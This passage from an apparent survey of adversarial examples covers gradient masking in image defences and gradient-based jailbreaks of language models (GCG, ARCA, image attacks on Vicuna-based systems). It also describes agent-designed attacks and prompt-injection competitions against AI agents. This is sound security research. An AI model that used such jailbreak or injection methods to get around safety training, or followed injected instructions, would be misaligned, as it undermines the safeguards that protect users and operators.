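Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack scales better. It picks stored points from another class and from the input's own class, then changes the input to bring it within a threshold distance of the first group and beyond that distance from the second. It picks the points again and updates the threshold every few steps. It also starts some runs at nearby training points whose label already differs from the input's, because runs from the original input can get stuck.

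They tested it on 3s and 5s from MNIST, with 1,000 training images of each, and compared it with an earlier version of their attack and with Yang and colleagues' region attacks.

| Neighbours (k) | Exact region attack | Approximate region attack | Earlier gradient attack | Improved gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (30 hours) | 2.48 (2 hours) | 3.43 (1 minute) | 2.75 (5 minutes) |
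| 3 | not run | 2.99 (11 hours) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 2.97 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | not run | 3.25 (44 hours) | 3.98 (1 minute) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

With one neighbour, Sitawarin and Wagner's improved gradient attack found perturbations 11% larger than the true minimum. With three or five, it found closer adversarial examples than the approximate region attack in less than 1% of the time. The gap between the improved attack and its predecessor was larger than the gap between the improved attack and the exact one, so the design of the gradient attack mattered more than whether the attack used gradients. Exact search can also take far less than 30 hours, since Wang and colleagues' rule for skipping regions lets an exact attack finish in minutes on a much larger MNIST training set.

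Sitawarin and Wagner's attack builds its loss from the stored points, so it belongs with the adapted gradient attacks, not with PGD. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) took a more general approach, training a small differentiable network to imitate the nearest-neighbour vote. They report higher success rates and smaller changes to the input than earlier attacks, including for large k.

Some nearest-neighbour classifiers compare a neural network's internal features instead of the images themselves. A region with flat sides in the feature space generally has curved sides in the space of images, so the convex programs no longer apply. A gradient attack still works because it can compute gradients through the network. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked three such classifiers, all proposed as defences, and under the improved attack none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network.

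## Defences and systems whose gradients mislead the attacker

A decision tree has no gradient, so an attacker knows in advance that PGD will fail. Gradient masking in a neural network is harder to notice, because the attack runs normally but finds few adversarial examples, which makes the network look robust. Many published defences got their good results from gradient masking, often unintentionally.

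### Three ways to lose a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks but came without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues traced the masking to three causes, which they called shattered, stochastic (random), and vanishing or exploding gradients.

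A gradient is shattered when a step in the defence has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier's margin is 0.9 − 2z, where z is the rounded value. At 0.3 the margin is 0.3. Moving the pixel to 0.31 doesn't change the margin, so the slope is zero and PGD leaves the pixel where it is. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) fixes this by running the real defence to get the margin but ignoring the rounding when it computes the slope. The slope is then −2, and the attack raises the pixel until it passes 0.45, where it rounds to 0.5 and the margin becomes −0.1. Xu and colleagues later treated their printer in much the same way.

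BPDA uses the substitute only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, in place of the step that lacks a useful gradient, the attack became much weaker or failed. The same problem arises with the smoothed decision trees.

Defences that randomly change the image or the network on each run produce random gradients. One defence resized each ImageNet photograph and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, the averaging method used to make the turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network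 was wrong on all ten random runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a loop before it classifies the image. The gradient through the loop is the product of the gradients of all the passes. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each pass doubles it, it grows by the same factor. An attacker can avoid computing the gradient through the loop by searching over a different variable. For example, Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that a generator G can produce. The attacker can search over the generator's input z, because a perfect version of the defence would leave G(z) unchanged.

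In practice, Defense-GAN finds the closest image only approximately, so it did not preserve the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, another defence with a long loop.

| Defence | Cause of masking | Accuracy in its designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
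|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Shattered and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing, ImageNet | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The two defences without gradient masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

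Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A network that combined this encoding with adversarial training appeared to keep 80% accuracy at the same limit, but BPDA lowered this to 30%. The network had trained on examples from an attack that masking had weakened, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

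### A margin of 110

Masking can also arise from rounding alone. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a score of 55 and the other −55, a margin of 110. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the wrong class a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e¹¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸

The slope of the cross-entropy loss is −p with respect to the correct score and +p with respect to the wrong one, where p is the probability the model gives the wrong class. When the margin between the scores is above about 104, p is smaller than the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the computer rounds both slopes to zero. Every pixel's slope is a weighted sum of these two, so it is also zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, even if a small change would reverse the scores. A random start helps only if it lands where the margin is below about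 104.

Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the margin to 11 and raises p to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Although p is still small, PGD under L∞ uses only the sign of each slope, so it can now take full steps. The attacker can also drop softmax and maximise the wrong score minus the correct one, which makes the slopes +1 and −1 however confident the network is. Neither method changes which images the network gets wrong.

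### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) used stronger attacks to get around all 13 defences they tested, which came from leading conferences. The table shows five of these defences, all on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

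| Defence | Accuracy in its own paper | Accuracy under the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Average the slope over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Remove unstable steps, change the loss |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 24% | under 0.5% | Change the loss |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Run PGD properly, then add another attack |
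| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Include the defence's random mixing |

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the network's scores jump, and the gradient before a jump is of little use for predicting the scores after it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging across 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall trend in the scores.

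A network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis method turns an image into a list of features and picks the class whose fixed target vector is closest. Its largest score was near 0 and the others near −200, a gap much like the margin of 110. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the scores and used PGD to move the features directly toward each wrong class's target, which made the network misclassify almost every image.

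One of the 13 defences detects adversarial examples by checking whether random noise changes the network's scores unusually. Its paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector easily spots PGD's examples because the network is abnormally confident on them, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's examples because noise easily pushes them back across the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its scores matched that image's. When they averaged the gradient over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the examples.

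The attack on the diverse ensemble needed almost no adaptation. The ensemble's designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack succeeded on the remaining images. It starts from a badly distorted image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the class boundary toward the original.

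### What each part of AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack automates several of these repairs. Its versions of PGD adjust their own step size and carry some momentum from one step to the next, so that a poor choice of step size is less likely to ruin the attack. One of them uses cross-entropy and another a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. Scores of 110, 0 and −10, with the first class correct, give a loss of −110/120, or about −0.92. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, so a very confident network's large scores don't by themselves flatten the slope the attacker follows.

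FAB, the minimum-distortion attack, treats the class boundary near the current image as flat, moves to the nearest point on it, and repeats. For a linear classifier, one move would be exact. FAB works with the raw scores, so softmax rounding doesn't affect it. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels and doesn't use gradients. Liang and colleagues note that it is usually weaker than the PGD variants, but that AutoAttack includes it for variety. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the network probably has gradient masking.

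AutoAttack still needs a rule for when to stop. Liang and colleagues found that the number of steps an attack needs varies from image to image, and that even 500 steps on CIFAR-10 could be too few. Their own solver checks whether it has reached a point where the gradient allows no further progress. This check would catch a run that stopped too early, but a masked gradient can also be zero, so a run could pass without having searched thoroughly.

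### Did gradient attacks really lose?

Generic gradient attacks failed badly in these studies, but most of the attacks that replaced them were also gradient attacks. The studies therefore don't by themselves show that generic gradient attacks are weaker than attacks that exploit a model's structure. Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when simpler attacks failed. They describe their attacks as consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the defences' own papers.

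The attackers used knowledge of the model mostly to choose a loss or to replace one step that gave poor gradients. None of these attacks listed the network's linear pieces or solved a mixed-integer program, so they count as adapted gradient attacks in the four grades from the first section. The attack on the diverse ensemble barely fits that grade, because ordinary PGD with better settings caused most of the drop in accuracy.

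Some of the defences might have given a structural attack an advantage. A solver that works with a network's raw scores can handle a margin of 110, and it could represent thermometer encoding with yes-or-no variables, much as Kantchelian and colleagues represented the tests in a tree. But the networks were generally far larger than those on which exact attacks finish, and nobody ran an exact attack for comparison. The studies show how much a gradient attack gains from being adapted to the defence, but not how many adversarial examples the adapted attack still missed.

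Adapting an attack also takes skill. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and they argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack can run the same tests on every model, but it won't identify a detector that checks for noise or a layer that needs a smooth substitute.

### Ballots with no defence at all

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in undefended networks. They trained six kinds of classifier to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. US voting-system guidelines would require vendors to publish how their machines read marks, so a white-box attack is realistic. However, none of these classifiers is used in a real vote-counting machine.

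The task is easy and the networks became extremely confident. On a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the slope was exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 test images. The cause was rounding in softmax, as in the example with a margin of 110. (One image that Mahmood and colleagues worked through had a margin of 97.8, which gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The 32-bit format can just represent that number, so this slope would vanish only if the software or hardware rounds such tiny values to zero.)

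DLR could not serve as a remedy because it needs at least three class scores, and a ballot bubble has only two classes. Mahmood and colleagues instead used only DLR's numerator, the wrong class's score minus the correct one's. They then ran AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD with each loss on two ResNet-20 networks, the second of which had also trained on artificial marks designed to be hard to classify.

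| Largest change to a pixel | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, repaired loss | Hard marks included, cross-entropy | Hard marks included, repaired loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

In the last row, the attacker can change the image in any way, including turning a blank bubble into a filled one. A successful attack would therefore reduce even an accurate classifier to 0%, so the 100% and 64.4% must come from a failed attack. Accuracy also rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit grew, although every adversarial example that works at 4/255 is still allowed at 16/255. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns among the signs of gradient masking.

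A network that masks its gradients can still be robust. The network trained on clear marks seems to resist small changes, since even the repaired attack almost never succeeded with changes of up to 16/255. Only an exact attack could show whether a few adversarial examples remain within that range. The network would still be a poor choice for an election, because it misreads many unclear marks.

For the physical test, Mahmood and colleagues considered a dishonest ballot printer who makes the machine read blank bubbles as filled. They printed attacked bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them, and cleaned the scans with a small network before classification. At a perturbation size of 16/255, which they judged unnoticeable on paper, all six classifiers misread all 500 digital files. After printing and scanning, a simple linear classifier still misread every bubble, the vision transformer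 CaiT misread 86%, another transformer, Twins, misread 16%, and the ResNet-20 misread about 4%. The other two networks misread none.

Success on digital files was a poor predictor of success on printed images, as in the 2016 experiments with printed photographs. The attack's gradient computation left out both the printer and the cleaning network, so an attacker who included them might do better.

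Even a modest success rate could matter in a close race. Mahmood and colleagues considered a contest with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the race blank. If a tenth of the attacked bubbles register as votes, and 30% of the voters whose ballots then show two choices submit them anyway, the trailing candidate wins by about half a point.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

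Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks on CIFAR-10 that resisted PGD with an L2 limit of 7.0 far better than ordinary networks did. Most of this advantage disappeared when they ran PGD with an L∞ limit instead.

| Training | L2 PGD, limit 7.0 | L∞ PGD, limit 8/255 | L∞ PGD, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 15.8% | 4.2% |
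| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 5.0% | 25.1% | 1.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 48.6% | 38.5% | 8.5% |

These figures also show that the L2 attack overstated the second network's accuracy by more than 51 points, because PGD failed to find adversarial examples that existed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 16/255 produces an L2 distance of √3072 × 16/255, or about 3.5. Every example that the L∞ attack found was therefore well inside the L2 limit, so the network's accuracy at that limit can be no higher than 4.2%, compared with the 56% measured using PGD.

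Zou and colleagues explain the difference by noting that L∞ PGD uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, which reinforcement learning had reduced. But their L2 attack also rescales each gradient to a fixed length, so size alone shouldn't matter there either. Rounding is one possible cause, though the paper doesn't test it. A slope of 10⁻²⁵ fits in 32 bits and keeps its sign, but computing the gradient's length requires squaring the slope, and 10⁻⁵⁰ rounds to zero.

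Under AutoAttack, the two networks without adversarial training had similar accuracy, 12.0% with reinforcement learning and 11.6% with ordinary training. Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 32.4%, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. The combination was also more robust to adversarial examples made on an ordinary network. On the harder datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, its advantage under AutoAttack was only about one percentage point. On ImageNet-100, the combination also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points.

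The CIFAR-10 lead is hard to interpret because Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's limit as 7.0 without naming the distance. If they meant L2, AutoAttack missed many examples too, because the L∞ results show that the combined network's accuracy is at most 8.5%. The limit may have been 7/255 in L∞, since the AutoAttack figures are close to those for L∞ PGD at 8/255. Both versions also used fairly weak adversarial training, with one-step attacks and a limit of only 3/255.

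Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried attacks designed for these classifiers. Two obvious candidates from the earlier studies are to average the slope over nearby points, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all, and to start from an example that already fools an ordinary network and refine it on the target. Until someone runs such attacks, the 32.4% is only an upper bound on the combined network's true accuracy under attack.

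## Language models: gradient search over words

Attackers who had repaired an image defence's gradient could follow it in small steps, because a pixel can change by any amount. A language model instead processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an early model). It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the computation has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But that gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding slightly, and a slightly moved embedding almost never matches any token, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens.

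The attacker's goal also differs, because there is usually no correct label to change. Instead, the attacker tries to make the model start its reply with a chosen text, and the loss measures how improbable that text is under the model. The attacker may write only a limited number of tokens. With 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs and about a million ways to change just one token of a given input.

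### A swap that the slope gets wrong

One backward pass estimates the effect of all million swaps. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the estimated change in the loss L from replacing token r with token w as

(e_w − e_r) · ∇L

where e_w and e_r are the two embeddings and ∇L is the slope at the current one. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one token to the other.

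Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e, the loss is 4 − 2e + 2e², and the current token's embedding is 0. The loss is then 4 and its slope is −2. The attacker wants to lower the loss and can replace the current token with token A or token B.

| Swap | Embedding | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| To B | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The estimate ranks A above B, although A makes the loss worse and B improves it. An attack on an image could move toward A, measure the slope again at 0.5, and stop there because the slope is zero. A text attack can stop partway only if a token lies at that point.

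*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models misbehave, limits its search to tokens near the current one for this reason. Other attacks use the estimate only to shortlist swaps, then run the model on many of them to see which work.

The shortlist is better for some tasks than for others. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured its quality while searching for text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They weren't attacking the model, but the search problem is much the same. Among swaps drawn from the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked tokens, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the top ranks held the largest gains. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient therefore gives some information about which swaps to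 try, but it is noisy.

### Cases with a known answer

In 2023, text attacks had little success against chat models trained to avoid harmful replies. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them on Vicuna, an open model of this kind. ARCA uses gradients to choose token swaps, while GBDA optimises a smooth mixture of tokens and converts it to text. When the attacks could write 30 tokens, ARCA made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. The low success rates could be due to Vicuna's robustness or to weak attacks.

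To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which every case was certain to have a solution. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they sampled a million at random.

After some passages, the next token is almost always the same. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. Carlini and colleagues kept passages like this and chose the rarest next token they had seen as the target. The attack then had to find any preceding text that produced the target, and brute force had already shown that at least one such text existed.

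They built eight sets of cases, in which the attacker could write 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and fixed the target's probability at one in a million. Because success rates were low, they also ran the attacks with up to ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution needed.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
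| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

With the original number of tokens, the better attack failed on almost nine in ten solvable cases. If "one in a million" means that one random sequence in a million works, then a million random guesses would have about a 63% chance of including one that works, though this would take a million runs of the model.

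Carlini and colleagues selected these cases only for their rarity, so the design didn't guarantee that gradient attacks would fail. By contrast, the planted adversarial examples that researchers used to check verifiers first had to survive a strong attack.

However, the rare targets were chosen to be hard, so the 11.1% doesn't measure how many solutions ARCA misses on ordinary tasks. Brute force was feasible only on GPT-2, which is also easier to attack than Vicuna. The test shows that failure against Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show that text attacks could break Vicuna.

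### The same language model, attacked through images

Some chat models also accept images. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of embeddings, which the language model processes along with the text. Pixels can change by small amounts, so the attacker can compute gradients from the model's output back to the picture and run ordinary PGD on the pixels.

Carlini and colleagues did this with three open systems, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They started from random-noise images and ran PGD for up to 500 steps, aiming for toxic phrases from the same collection as the text attacks. The attack succeeded every time on all three systems.

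The result for Mini GPT-4 is the most informative because its language model is Vicuna with unchanged parameters. At least 92% of the text attacks on Vicuna had failed, but attacks that made small changes to a continuous input succeeded every time. The model's gradients were therefore good enough to guide an attack, and the discrete tokens were probably the main obstacle for the text attacks.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. An attacker can adjust far more numbers in an image than in 30 tokens, and Carlini and colleagues set no tight limit on how much the image could change. An image can also produce embeddings that no text could, so a successful image attack doesn't prove that a successful text attack exists. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that better text attacks would break models like Vicuna.

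### How much the gradient adds

Support for the conjecture came within weeks. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which presented what they call the first automated jailbreak of large language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safety training. Carlini and Nasr were also on this team. The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in 88% of attempts, and Llama 2, another open chat model, in 57%.

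GCG still uses the unreliable linear estimate to propose swaps, but chooses among them by their actual loss. Much of its strength seems to come from that check. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) gave 14 text attacks the same amount of computation on four open models and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached on 180 tasks. HotFlip, which relies on the estimate and never checks the loss, came last by a significant margin. The two best attacks were the GCG variants PAL and MAC, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5.

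Another attack, RAL, is a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it tests many random swaps. It averaged about 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for GCG, the standard gradient attack.

PAL's lead over RAL suggests that the gradient still helps, but the two attacks tested different numbers of candidates at each step, which may explain part of the lead. Ranks also don't measure how far any attack was from the best possible loss.

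Panfilov, Romov and colleagues provide some evidence on that in *Claudini* (2026). They had AI agents write and test new attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. In one task, an attack had to find 15 tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Solutions should exist, since 15 tokens leave room for the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. The table gives the average loss for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on targets the agents had not seen. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target.

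| Attack | Loss |
|---|---|
| Strongest published attack, default settings | 4.02 |
| Same attack after automatic tuning | 2.45 |
| Best attack designed by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| Best attack designed by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |
| Search that starts from the target text itself | 0.04 |

The last row comes from another agent, GPT-5.5, which put the target into the input from the beginning. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this from their main comparison because it exploits the task and doesn't improve the search. But it does show that inputs with a loss of about 0.04 existed. The tuned published attack's loss was still far above that, and the best newly designed attacks were slightly above it.

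The agents got most of their improvement by recombining and tuning parts of published attacks. Claude's best attack still followed gradients and was built on a method that, like GBDA, optimises a smooth mixture of tokens. GBDA's poor performance in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison therefore doesn't rule out this kind of optimisation.

The new attacks also did better on more realistic tasks. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads for a user. The best agent-designed attacks made it output a chosen word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published attack after tuning.

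### Search programs and people

Many attacks on chat models use persuasive messages instead of gradients or random token swaps. A person can write these messages, or another language model can write them and revise them in response to the target's replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such methods, along with reinforcement learning and GCG. The attacks broke most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

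Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other methods. Their results provide little direct evidence for that ranking, because they ran GCG on only one defence. GCG succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

They did compare their search program with people. More than 500 participants entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they ran the search program on 29 of the same scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker had to trick an AI agent into carrying out a hidden instruction.

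| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

The humans' 100% score includes every scenario that anyone broke, so it compares one run of the program with the combined results of up to several hundred people. The program did better against individuals. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and it beat two of them. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to improve the program's score, because results varied a lot between runs.

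This comparison doesn't include a gradient attack, and several of the target models were commercial models whose gradients outsiders can't compute. We therefore don't know how gradient attacks, search programs and people would rank on the same tasks. The successful people and programs relied on how the model interpreted the text, which a search over individual tokens doesn't take into account, and not on structure in the sense of linear pieces or tree leaves.

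### Nothing exact to compare with

On small image classifiers, an exact search could show how much a gradient attack had missed. No exact attack seems to exist for a language model of practical size. These models are transformers, which multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so they don't divide into linear pieces as a ReLU network does.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues developed the first robustness verification algorithm for transformers (*Robustness Verification for Transformers*, 2020) and applied it to models that classify text as positive or negative. The algorithm computes certified bounds, not exact answers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) aimed for exact verification, and researchers were still working on more precise methods in 2026 (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*). A language model with 8 billion parameters, small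 by current standards, is about 100,000 times as large as the largest vision transformer in the 2025 verification competition.

Theoretical results suggest that no efficient method works for all transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer give a particular answer. For one class of transformers, no algorithm can always solve this problem when inputs can be any length. Limiting the length makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard in the worst case.

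An attacker limited to a fixed number of tokens can find the best attack by trying every possible text. For two tokens on GPT-2, this means about 2.5 billion runs of the model, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. For 20 tokens, it is infeasible. Researchers therefore can't measure how far a text attack falls short of the optimum on the models people use. They can only test attacks on tasks with a known solution, such as rare next tokens or random targets, and an attack may do better or worse on the tasks that matter in practice.

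## Which adversarial examples carry over to other models

Someone attacking a commercial chat model or a car's sign reader usually can't compute its gradients, so they often craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model and rely on them to transfer to the target. Most of the comparisons so far scored an attack on a single model, by how small a change it needed or how many inputs it broke. The attack that scores best this way can transfer poorly to a different model.

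### Past the boundary

Take the linear model with weights 3 and −1 as the surrogate, and a similar model as the target:

surrogate: f(x) = 3x₀ − x₁

target: g(x) = 3x₀ + x₁ − 2

Each model is right as long as its score is positive, and both give the input (1, 1) a score of 2. Both boundaries are an L2 distance of 0.63 from this input, but in different directions. An exact attack on the surrogate returns the nearest point on the surrogate's boundary, (0.4, 1.2). The table shows the results at that point and farther along the same line.

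| Length of the step (L2) | Point reached | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | (0.4, 1.2) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.79 | (0.25, 1.25) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.05, 1.32) | −1.16 | −0.53 |

The minimum-distortion example doesn't transfer, because the target model still gives the right answer. Any distortion beyond 0.79 fools both models. PGD with a limit of 1 would reach the last row, since it keeps raising the loss after the surrogate's answer has changed.

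Here the exact attack moves in the right direction but stops too soon. It can also find an example in a region that other models don't share. In the pair of small trees where the leaf-tuple attack got stuck, inputs from 1 to 2 were adversarial, and so were inputs of 3 or more. Suppose the band from 1 to 2 is an accident of the training data, and an ensemble trained on other data lacks it. The exact attack's example at 1 then fools only the first ensemble, and moving it further, to 2.5, fools neither. The leaf-tuple attack's example at 3 is three times as far away as necessary, but it fools both.

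### Confidence and size

The basic Carlini–Wagner attack also stops near the decision boundary, but raising a parameter, κ, makes it continue until the target class leads by that amount. Carlini and Wagner made such high-confidence examples on an ordinary network and used them to fool one protected by defensive distillation.

*TREND* (2020) found that PGD examples transferred more readily than those from DeepFool or from the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples tended to be low-confidence and tailored to one network. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer but also made the changes larger under both L2 and L∞. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether PGD did better because of the direction of its changes or because it changed the images more.

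Adversarial examples transfer more often when the changes to the image are larger. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) made adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network and tried them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the first network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second grew by more than 20%. At ε = 16, one-step examples transferred best and iterative least-likely-class examples worst. The attacks ranked in the same order when tested on how well their examples still worked through a camera.

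But attacks with the same ε can differ in L2 size, and the one-step attack's changes are nearly as large as the limit allows. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested the effect of L2 size on four commercial image-recognition services, using changes with an L∞ size of 0.1 and the largest L2 size that this allows, chosen without explicit gradient information. These changes caused misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google's service, 36.7% on Baidu's, 25.4% on Aliyun's and 16.5% on Amazon's, more than many real attacks achieved with the same L∞ limit. The paper concludes that transfer depends closely on L2 size and not on L∞ size. If so, some of the advantage of one-step attacks may come from L2 size alone.

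### From one kind of classifier to another

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer between five kinds of MNIST classifier: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They had to tailor the attack to each model used to create the examples.

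| Source | Attack |
|---|---|
| Neural network, logistic regression | One step by the sign of the gradient |
| Nearest neighbour | The same step on a smooth substitute |
| Linear SVM | A step at right angles to the correct class's boundary |
| Decision tree | A search for a nearby leaf with another class |

The tree attack starts at the leaf that the image reaches and climbs until it finds a neighbouring branch containing a leaf of another class. It then changes the features tested on the path between the two leaves, so that the image reaches the new leaf. This heuristic search of the tree's structure doesn't try to minimise the change, although in practice it alters very few pixels.

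Papernot and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples transfer between models of the same kind by splitting the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and training one model of each kind on each set. Examples made for one logistic regression fooled another more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. Examples transferred somewhat less well between SVMs, between trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers.

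They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and tested each model on the adversarial examples made on every model. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on the logistic regression model, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made on. The neural network was the hardest, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models was wrong on 44.14% of the logistic regression model's examples.

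Comparing the tree's examples with the others doesn't support a general conclusion about structure-exploiting attacks, because the tree's changes were much smaller. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the other attacks so that the average change was 11.5% by their L1 measure, but the tree attack has no setting for size, and its changes averaged 1.05%. A change eleven times smaller would probably transfer less well whatever method produced it. The tree attack also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, so the experiment doesn't test how well provably minimal examples transfer.

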